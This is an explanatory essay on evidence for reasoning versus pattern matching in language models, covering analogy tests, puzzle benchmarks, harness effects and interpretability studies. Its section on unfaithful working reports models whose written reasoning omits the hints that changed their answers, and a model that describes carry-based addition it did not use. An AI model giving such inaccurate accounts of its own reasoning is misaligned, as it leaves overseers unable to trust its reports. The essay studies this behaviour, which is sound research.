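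Task demands are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. One is to show a model, for example, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The other is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Checking the probabilities gave different and often better results. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill, and young children speak grammatically long before they have it. Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

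Unequal demands can also make comparisons between language models and people unfair. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

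A model can also fail because it doesn't do enough computation before answering. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its computation as many times as the researcher chooses before it produces a word. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a story about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

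The last factor is interference between mechanisms. In the small network that learned modular addition, stored answers kept causing errors for a while after a general method had formed.

### How to test an excuse

A sceptic can object that a model's defenders can blame any failure on auxiliary factors, such as the prompt, the length of the answer or the way the text was split into tokens. When one excuse fails they can try another, so the claim that the model has the ability would be impossible to refute.

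This is a fair objection to excuses that nobody checks. But blaming an auxiliary factor is a claim about what caused the failure, and researchers can test it. If the factor was responsible, the score should recover when they remove it, while scores on tasks that don't involve the factor should stay about the same. Without comparing those other tasks, a recovery is hard to interpret, because some changes, such as a clearer prompt or more time, can raise scores on almost everything.

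Models used to be bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, because a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Putting spaces between the letters, so that each becomes a separate token, can test this explanation. If the splitting caused the error, the model should now count the r's correctly, and its score on counting the names in a list should not change. If it still miscounts the r's, the splitting does not explain the error.

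The change must not perform the task for the model. For example, numbering the r's in the prompt would also raise the score, but it would show nothing about whether the model can count. Defenders also have to apply the factor consistently. In the worked example with base-9 sums, it made both success and failure weaker evidence.

### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a more careful version of the argument from failure, which they call the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to wonder whether the student cheated or had memorized the questions. For a language model, the reasoning goes like this:

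1. If a model has a certain cognitive ability, it should do well across every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of one of these types.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and people should be less confident that the model has it.

This conclusion is weaker than "the model only matches patterns". It lowers confidence in one explanation without establishing a replacement, so it does not rely on step 4 of the argument from failure, which is unsupported.

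Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy can provide evidence, but they think it is difficult to apply, partly because a failure may be explained equally well without supposing that the ability is missing. Some of these explanations involve auxiliary factors, and the systematic errors that psychologists have found in people suggest others.

In the Moses illusion, people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" and answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Early or smaller language models often did the same. Models have also had trouble with altered versions of an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the father's injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the question said that the mother,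 not the father, had died. Grzankowski and colleagues think both mistakes may come from connecting a question too quickly with a learned answer.

People also make predictable memory errors. After studying a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Psychologists explain this error by the listed words' association with "sleep", but they don't conclude that people can think only by association.

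These parallels show that this kind of mistake is compatible with reasoning, but not that models make it as rarely as people do. In "The Riddle Riddle", most of the models looked for a trick in plain questions far more often than people did. People who fall for the Moses illusion also usually recognize the mistake when someone points it out. How often a mistake occurs, and whether it continues after a hint, is therefore better evidence about whether an ability is missing than whether the mistake ever occurs.

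Another difficulty is deciding how narrowly to define an ability, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. On a very narrow definition of belief, a system that never felt this discomfort would have no beliefs, while on a very broad one even a chess computer would have them.

The base-9 question raises the same problem. If the ability is "adding in base 10", failing in base 9 is irrelevant, because that ability was never enough for the task. If it is "adding in any base", the failure counts, but many adults who add well in daily life would fail too. Someone defending the model could also keep narrowing the definition until it covered only the questions the model gets right. To prevent this, researchers need to define the ability and specify which changes to a problem preserve its structure before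 they run the test.

### Unfamiliar methods

Sceptics sometimes accept that a model does a task well but deny that it has the underlying ability, because its method is unlike a person's. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality. They imagine a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition, but not the one people use. If the algorithm works on new sums, they argue, the model is competent at addition.

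One could argue that human thought is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities when they decide what to look for, but they object to making every feature of human thought a requirement. If an ability had to run on nerve cells by definition, no computer could have it, and experiments would be irrelevant.

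Someone can criticize an unusual method without being a chauvinist in this sense. The add-one rule is a bad way to add in base 9 because it fails on some sums, and it would be just as bad if people used it.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies depends on both whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure and whether solving a problem by an unfamiliar method counts as having the ability. In a typical problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must say what "i j k l" becomes. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

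In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of the analogy problems in the study, including problems of this kind. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to solve new problems by analogy without training on them.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West responded by telling GPT-3 to use the alphabet in a shuffled order, and it did badly. Lewis and Mitchell then tested both people and models more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, made other alphabets out of symbols, and included the alphabet in every question.

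People answered 75% of the problems correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack the generality of human analogy-making. They had also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets, an approach borrowed from *Reasoning or Reciting?* When asked which letter followed a given letter, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time.

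Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that counting was the obstacle. One of the shuffled alphabets begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r". They argued that a model has to convert the letters into positions to work out how "b f z t" became "b f z n", and that this requires precise counting, which language models were known to do badly.

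They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a program to look up the letters' positions. It solved 70 of 120 problems (58%), not significantly different from people's results. It did about as well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it was probably not repeating published answers.

This first experiment varied more than the ability to count. The ordinary GPT-4 was told to give only its answer, while the version that could run code usually wrote out its working. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added controls in the published version of the paper. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% of the problems right, and the version with code got 22.5% when told not to run any, so running code must account for most of the difference between the two versions. Writing out its working without code helped GPT-4 somewhat but left it well below people. GPT-4 also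 correctly stated how far apart two letters were in only 10.8% of cases.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) were not persuaded. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they pointed out that the example can be solved without knowing that b is the sixth letter. It is enough to know that n comes after t, and GPT-4 had passed the test of naming the next letter. They added that the designers of these problems had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. The code also helped less with problems that involved putting letters in order or replacing a letter that breaks a sequence.

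The two sides relied on different tests. Naming the letter after t required GPT-4 to apply a relation it had been given, while solving the analogy required it first to notice that t and n stood in that relation, which is closer to judging how far apart they are. GPT-4 was excellent at naming the next letter and very poor at judging distance, so Webb and colleagues had found a real and specific weakness.

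It is less clear that the weakness is auxiliary, because finding the relation between two things is a large part of making an analogy. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), a study of what happens inside language models, treats extracting a relation and applying it as the two parts of the task, and reports that applying it is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. If the program found the relation, it did some of the work the test was supposed to measure, as a calculator would in an arithmetic test.

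Webb and colleagues answer that GPT-4 itself wrote the program and turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which is also how people use analogies. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the solution only because people don't write code to solve such problems. But the answer supports a claim about GPT-4 with a code interpreter more strongly than one about GPT-4 alone.

The results on one problem type are also evidence against the explanation that counting is GPT-4's only obstacle. Turning "a b b c d" into "a b c d" only requires removing a repeated letter, without judging any distances, yet Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on these problems too.

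Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure on a task that doesn't involve alphabets. Webb and colleagues had invented digit matrices, three-by-three grids in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the missing cell, which was always in the bottom right-hand corner. Lewis and Mitchell tried moving the missing cell and, separately, replacing the digits with symbols.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
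|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Missing cell in a random position | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original grids and almost as well with symbols as with digits, so it had not simply learned sequences of familiar numbers. But its accuracy fell by 33 points when the gap moved. It correctly located the gap in all nine cases of a separate check, so it probably understood the format.

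A defender could say that GPT-4 was trained to continue text and had trouble going back to fill a gap. That would be another auxiliary factor, which could be tested by, for example, letting the model write out its working first. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and did not test this, and they left models trained to reason at length for future work. Their results therefore show that GPT-4's analogical ability in 2023 was fragile, but not how much of that fragility could be removed by having it write out its working.

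In a third kind of problem, GPT-4 had to say which of two stories was more analogous to another. It was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. GPT-4 averaged 86%, so it was less robust than people but more accurate overall, which someone looking only for a failure of robustness would miss.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

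A similar dispute began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, using puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
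- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places.
- In River Crossing, pairs consisting of an actor and an agent cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a required pattern.

A program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle, both kinds of model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limits.

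Even when given a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers had expected following a procedure to be easier than finding one. They concluded that the models' abilities do not generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the language model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained errors, but some of its objections were serious. He argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on answer length. Solving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Some answers included a statement that the model was stopping to avoid writing too much.

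The length limit can explain failures only on the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full list of moves takes about 10,000 tokens for ten discs and 82,000 for thirteen. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten discs.

Accumulating mistakes are a better explanation. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will solve a tower of five discs (31 moves) about 73% of the time, one of eight discs (255 moves) 8% of the time, and one of ten about 0.003% of the time. Accuracy would therefore collapse even though the model was equally good at every move. This would also explain why giving the models the procedure did not help, since a model that knows the procedure can still make mistakes in carrying it out. It does not explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder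 puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and they did well. Asking for a program removes the need for a long answer, but it also changes the task. Many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

His other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across under the rules. Shojaee and colleagues were plainly wrong to count the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. But the models also failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two. Neither impossibility nor the length of the answer explains that failure, because the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings and the same model could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves.

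Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size in training. Another possible reason is that River Crossing with a small boat requires the solver to look ahead and sometimes bring people back, while in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines each move. Testing the models on a little-known puzzle that follows a simple rule, as the Tower of Hanoi does, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

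Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later tried removing the obstacles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few steps at a time, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs, so a limit on the length of a single answer could not fully explain the failures. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

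The river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs of actors and agents needs a boat that holds at least four people. With such a boat, two pairs can cross and one pair return, over and over, until everyone is across. This simple pattern always works because no actor is ever separated from their own agent. A model can repeat it for 100 pairs without being able to solve the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two.

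In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues kept occasional mistakes from accumulating. They gave the model the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, and asked for one move at a time. The system asked for each move repeatedly and accepted an answer only when the model had given it sufficiently more often than any alternative. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

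This is good evidence that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi came from slips over a long sequence, not from an inability to make the individual moves. Shojaee and colleagues had found that the procedure alone did not help, so the recovery probably came from dividing the task and checking each move. But the experiment gave the model both the rule and the division into steps, so it does not show that the model could have planned the solution.

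People might well also make an error when writing out a thousand moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. But a person who understood the procedure could notice a mistake and go back, or explain why the answer would be too long to write. The models' failure shows that they could not be relied on to carry out long procedures unaided.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Language models now often work inside other software, so a score can depend on that software as well as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. It builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls other programs and keeps track of what has happened so far.

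In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the difference was not progress over time.

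The Standard harness does not favor any company's models, and the foundation uses its scores to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the information available to the model at each step. In a long game, the record of earlier moves can become too large to keep in full, and a player who forgets what a button did may have to discover it again.

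The 62.7% therefore measures how well GPT-6 Astra plays under the same conditions as other models, and the 99.9% measures how well it plays with software suited to it. People choosing between models need the first figure, but the second shows more about what GPT-6 Astra can do under good conditions, as long as the adapter doesn't do the reasoning. The same conditions don't always suit different models equally well, and Lampinen made a similar point about comparing people with models on nested sentences.

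The Next Web credited the harness in its headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The harness clearly accounts for much of the difference in scores, but that doesn't mean the harness can discover the rules of a game. The lower score is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability to solve the remaining games, because it solved nearly all of them with different support.

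If the gain comes from better access to earlier information, it should appear mainly in long games. In games short enough for the whole record to fit, GPT-6 Astra should do about equally well with either harness. Researchers could also run a much weaker model with a comparable adapter. If that model also scored close to 100%, the adapter would probably be supplying much of the ability that the test was meant to measure.

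## What direct evidence of reasoning or pattern matching looks like

Removing an obstacle can show that a model's failure wasn't due to a missing ability, but it doesn't show how the model gets things right. Anyone who claims that a model reasons, or that it only matches patterns, needs evidence for that specific claim. They can state in advance which results would prove them wrong. They can check whether the steps a model writes out are sound and whether its answer depends on them. If they have access to the network's weights, they can also look for steps in its internal computation.

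### Predictions that could fail

Suppose a model does sums by recalling memorized answers, by relying on heuristics, or by following a general procedure, which here means column addition that works in any base. These accounts predict different results:

| Test | Memorized answers | Heuristics | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly written sums | Almost all wrong | Right where the rules cover the numbers | As good as on published sums of the same length |
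| A changed rule, such as base 9 | The base-10 total | Right only where a shortcut happens to fit | Mostly right |
| Longer sums | Almost all wrong | A sharp drop outside the familiar range | A gradual decline as slips add up |
| Type of error | The answer to a similar published sum | Totals with the right size or last digit but wrong elsewhere | Totals that are out by a missed carry |
| Result that would count heavily against it | Success on many long random sums | Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of sum | Wrong answers that are mostly base-10 totals |

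The prediction about longer sums can be exact. If a model gets each column right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 90% of ten-digit sums right and 67% of forty-digit sums. So if a model scores 90% on ten digits, anyone who believes it follows a general procedure should expect about 67% on forty. A score of 5% would be evidence against that belief unless an auxiliary factor explained it.

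Errors can be just as informative. The sum of 4,768 and 3,575 is 8,343. Someone who adds column by column and forgets the carry from the units gets 8,333. Forgetting only the carry from the tens or the hundreds makes the total too low by exactly 100 or 1,000. A model that combines a rough estimate of the total with a rule for its last digit might answer 8,363, which no single missed carry would produce.

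A sceptic has to be equally specific, because the claim that a model "matches patterns" rules out no results until someone names the pattern. A model that used the add-one rule for base 9, for example, would get sums such as 21 + 34 wrong. McCoy and colleagues were this specific when they predicted, before testing, that GPT-4 would decode probable messages better than improbable ones.

A model may also use different methods for different sums. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it can fit almost any score unless its defenders say beforehand which method the model uses for which sums. For example, if they expect heuristics on three-digit sums and column addition on ten-digit ones, the model should make different kinds of errors as the numbers get longer.

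### Judging the working as well as the answer

More than one account of a model can predict its answers well, because a large enough collection of heuristics gives the same answers as a general procedure on every sum anyone is likely to test. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to judge how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right.

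They define reasoning as a search that connects a question to its answer through intermediate steps. In a treasure hunt, for example, each clue determines where to go next, and the players don't know how many clues there are until they find the treasure. In symbols, the searcher starts from a problem x and computes s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. Each result guides the choice of the next operation, and the search ends at the first step k where a test H(x, sₖ) confirms that the searcher has reached the goal.

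A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. A hunt with enough clues will generally need more operations than that. Writing out the clues gets around the limit, because the model can read the last one it wrote and continue from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal for both the limit and the way around it. In an idealized setting, a model that can write a given number of tokens can carry out any computation with that number of steps.

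This is partly why Nwadike and colleagues concentrate on written working, which for them includes program code and records of calls to other software. They accept that a model could reason internally, but outside researchers usually can't inspect the leading models' weights, whereas they can read whatever working a company lets them see.

A model's written working is valid if each step is correct and the steps fit together, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. It can have either property without the other. For example, a model might get the answer to a sum, 63, by adding one to 62. If it writes that down as its method, the working is faithful but invalid, because the rule fails on other sums. If it writes out a correct column addition instead, the working is valid but unfaithful.

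A test score alone is the weakest evidence of reasoning on the scale that Nwadike and colleagues propose. Publishing the steps of a model's solutions adds little if nobody checks them. Researchers who check them can report the average share of valid steps or the share of solutions in which every step is valid, and these can differ greatly. If a model writes two ten-step solutions and gets one step wrong, 95% of its steps are valid but only half of its solutions are fully valid.

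Checking a model's written steps doesn't show that the model relied on them. To test that, researchers can change a step that ought to matter, such as a carried digit, and see whether the final answer changes to match. Nadgir and colleagues trained a small model to write out every equation. By this test, it relied heavily on those equations, since it tended to follow even one that didn't belong to the problem.

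But the test can penalize good reasoning. A model that notices the wrong digit in its working and corrects it will still get the right answer, so it will look as though it ignored the working. To tell whether the model corrected the error or ignored the working, researchers would have to read what it writes after the altered step.

### Working that leaves out the cause

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25%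 of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In the other cases, the model's working gave an argument for answer A but not the likely reason the model had switched to A. This is a serious problem for an admirer whose main evidence is that a model's working looks sensible. But it supports a sceptic's case less than it seems to, because the researchers supplied the shortcut themselves. The experiment doesn't show that the models relied on hidden shortcuts when they answered questions without hints.

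Zaman and Srivastava (2025), whom Nwadike and colleagues discuss, object that tests like this treat incomplete working as if it were irrelevant. A hint can influence the steps without appearing in them, and the steps may still lead to the answer. They also report that models can look considerably more faithful under other criteria, for example when researchers sample more responses. Their objection is sound as far as it goes, because a missing mention of a hint can't establish that a model's working plays no part in its answers. Establishing that requires showing that the answers stay the same when the working is altered or removed.

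Models can also misdescribe a method they have just used. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers traced the addition of 36 and 59 inside Claude 3.5. Some parts of the network computed that the total was around 92, others computed that it ended in 5, and combining these results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one. People's explanations of addition are common in training text, so the model could have learned to give that explanation separately from learning to add.

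### A network that changed its method

The example of 36 and 59 shows why researchers look inside networks when they can. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account so far of a network's method. It describes the small network that memorized modular sums before it learned to calculate them. The sums used the numbers from 0 to 112 and wrapped around to 0 at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

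It ended up adding by rotation:

1. The network places each number on a circle. It represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. It combines the two rotations with a school identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for sines.
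3. For every possible answer c, it rotates back by c and computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results for each c.

Rotation handles the wrapping automatically, because 126 steps around a circle of 113 end in the same place as 13 steps. A single slow rotation would not be precise enough, because at a frequency of 1 the wrong answer, 12, would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 13, which would score 1. If the five frequencies count equally, 13 scores 5 and 12 scores about −2.

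Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. When they removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, its predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except those frequencies, its prediction error fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the rotations to the output (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the network did worse than random guessing. If the network had been using a stored table, with the rotations as a by-product, removing a frequency or blocking the signals should have done little harm, and keeping only the frequencies should have ruined its predictions.

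The researchers also tracked how the network's method changed during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over on those pairs. The scores hardly changed in that time. The network still got the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong, apparently because leftover stored answers interfered. Training removed these answers between about pass 9,400 and pass 14,000, and only then did the network start answering new pairs correctly.

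Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed the networks to remove the stored answers, because the rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than a table of answers does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks in these experiments did not switch from stored answers to the rotation method.

A tester who saw only the answers would have made the argument from failure for thousands of training passes, while a general method was forming inside the network. The tester would have described the network's performance correctly but been increasingly wrong about its competence. The case is unusually clear because Nanda and colleagues could measure both performance and competence.

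### Arithmetic by many small rules

Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic in a less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17. Studdiford and Lupyan did much the same with attention heads. The researchers counted a part as important if the swap made the right answer less likely or the other problem's answer more likely, and they call the important parts together a circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit reproduced 96% of the full model's performance on these problems, by their measure. In the middle and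 later layers, it needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them.

Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. The researchers sorted the patterns into types, such as one of the numbers or the result falling within a range, and classified 91% of the most important neurons. When they switched off the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy generally fell more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others.

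Simple rules can give an exact answer when they overlap. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. None of these rules does the subtraction or stores this particular problem. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorization or a robust algorithm.

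This is direct evidence for the explanation that the argument from success leaves out. It also explains correct answers, because the researchers looked for the circuit using only problems that the models got right. A sceptic could hardly ask for a better kind of evidence of pattern matching, since it identifies the patterns and shows what happens without them.

The finding may not extend to other arithmetic. Llama 3 receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to add column by column. A model that writes out a long sum digit by digit may use quite different circuits. The criterion for matching neurons to patterns was also fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a pattern exceeded 60%.

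The modular addition network is also more similar to these heuristics than the word "heuristics" suggests. It too adds up imperfect signals, the outputs of five rotations that are each too imprecise to be reliable alone, so combining such signals doesn't distinguish a heuristic from an algorithm. But the five rotations all follow the same rule, which covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 112, while a collection of separate ranges and endings might cover only the numbers for which the model learned a pattern in training. Testing numbers that the ranges don't cover would show whether this is the case, and Nikankin and colleagues' list of patterns could help someone choose those numbers in advance.

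### Wrong answers that pass through the right one

Memorization and calculation can also work together on a single answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small networks on four-digit sums and deliberately gave them wrong totals for 5% of the training examples. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the correct total is 5485. No general method of addition would produce these wrong totals, so a network could learn them only by memorizing them.

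The networks learned to add first. Early in training, they gave the correct totals even for sums that were labeled with wrong totals, although they had never seen the correct ones. They later memorized the wrong totals but still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then compared two accounts of what happens when a trained network recalls a wrong total. The network might retrieve the stored answer without doing the addition, in which case there should be no trace of the correct total inside it. Or it might do the addition anyway and then replace the result. To decide between these accounts, they converted the signal at each layer into the answer the network would give if it stopped there, focusing on the first digit of the total.

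At the third of the networks' four layers, this provisional answer was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, it was almost always the wrong digit. The networks apparently began to compute the correct total before replacing it.

A second task gave stronger evidence because the researchers could interfere with a known intermediate step. It used questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" To work out the answer, a network has to identify the mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. A network that has memorized a wrong answer to the whole question doesn't need to identify Drew. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew, recall of the memorized wrong answers became substantially worse, though not as bad as performance on questions the network had to work out.

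The networks had built their memories on top of the general method. Du and colleagues saw how this worked for 3536 + 4028, which the network had learned with the wrong total, 6108. One important neuron responded to certain ranges of totals, including the correct total, 7564. After the network memorized the wrong total, that neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of responses stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, the networks mostly stopped giving the wrong totals but still added new numbers correctly.

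This result weakens the assumption, shared by the argument from success and the argument from failure, that remembered and calculated answers come from separate processes. It also means a wrong answer doesn't show that the right one was never computed. However, the networks were small and learned only these tasks. They also learned the general method before memorizing the exceptions, whereas networks trained on modular addition memorize first, so the way memory and calculation combine may depend on how training proceeds.

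Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in language models trained on ordinary text. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the method measures how much slightly changing a part of the model raises its average prediction error. The average rises a lot for parts that help with many kinds of text, but hardly at all for parts that matter greatly to only a few specific passages.

When Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of language models that had little average effect, the models became much worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory. They largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given. However, they got worse at arithmetic, which fits the finding that models do short sums with many specialized rules.

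This could be evidence that logical problem solving doesn't depend on recitation. Showing that recitation can work without the more general parts would take a further experiment, and the results on wrong totals suggest that it might depend on them. Good performance after the removal also doesn't show that the remaining parts carry out a sound procedure, since a widely useful heuristic would survive the removal too.

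### Kinds of understanding, side by side

Beckmann and Queloz combine findings like these into an account of understanding. They see it as grasping connections and distinguish three forms of it.

Understanding a concept involves recognizing the same thing in different forms. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they amplified this pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote.

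State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and tracking how those facts change. The main example is the network trained on lists of Othello moves. Its success on unseen games didn't show whether it relied on local rules, but evidence from inside the network partly answers that question. Researchers could read the state of every square from the network's activity with near-perfect accuracy once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

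Principled understanding connects facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is modular addition, where a network replaced thousands of separate answers with a compact method. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the network acquired it in training and can't adapt it afterwards. A network that learned to add any pair of numbers that wrap around at 113 couldn't use that method for numbers that wrap around at 114. Finding a new rule during a test is a separate ability, which they think models find harder.

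Beckmann and Queloz warn against concluding that models usually understand what they are doing, because training produces a "motley mix" of many mechanisms that operate on the same task at the same time. Even the Othello network, which keeps a record of the board, also has rules that apply only to particular squares, and it seems to rely less on that record towards the end of a game.

A poor mechanism can also override a sound one. Researchers have found circuits that follow the form of a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises. But models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "apples are vegetations, and vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions." Other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are, and they can outweigh the circuit that follows the form.

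In that case, the model's mistake isn't evidence that it lacks a logical circuit, and a correct answer to a plausible syllogism wouldn't show that the circuit had produced it. To support a claim about a particular answer, researchers have to find out which mechanism determined it, for example by switching off the logical circuit and checking whether the answer changes.

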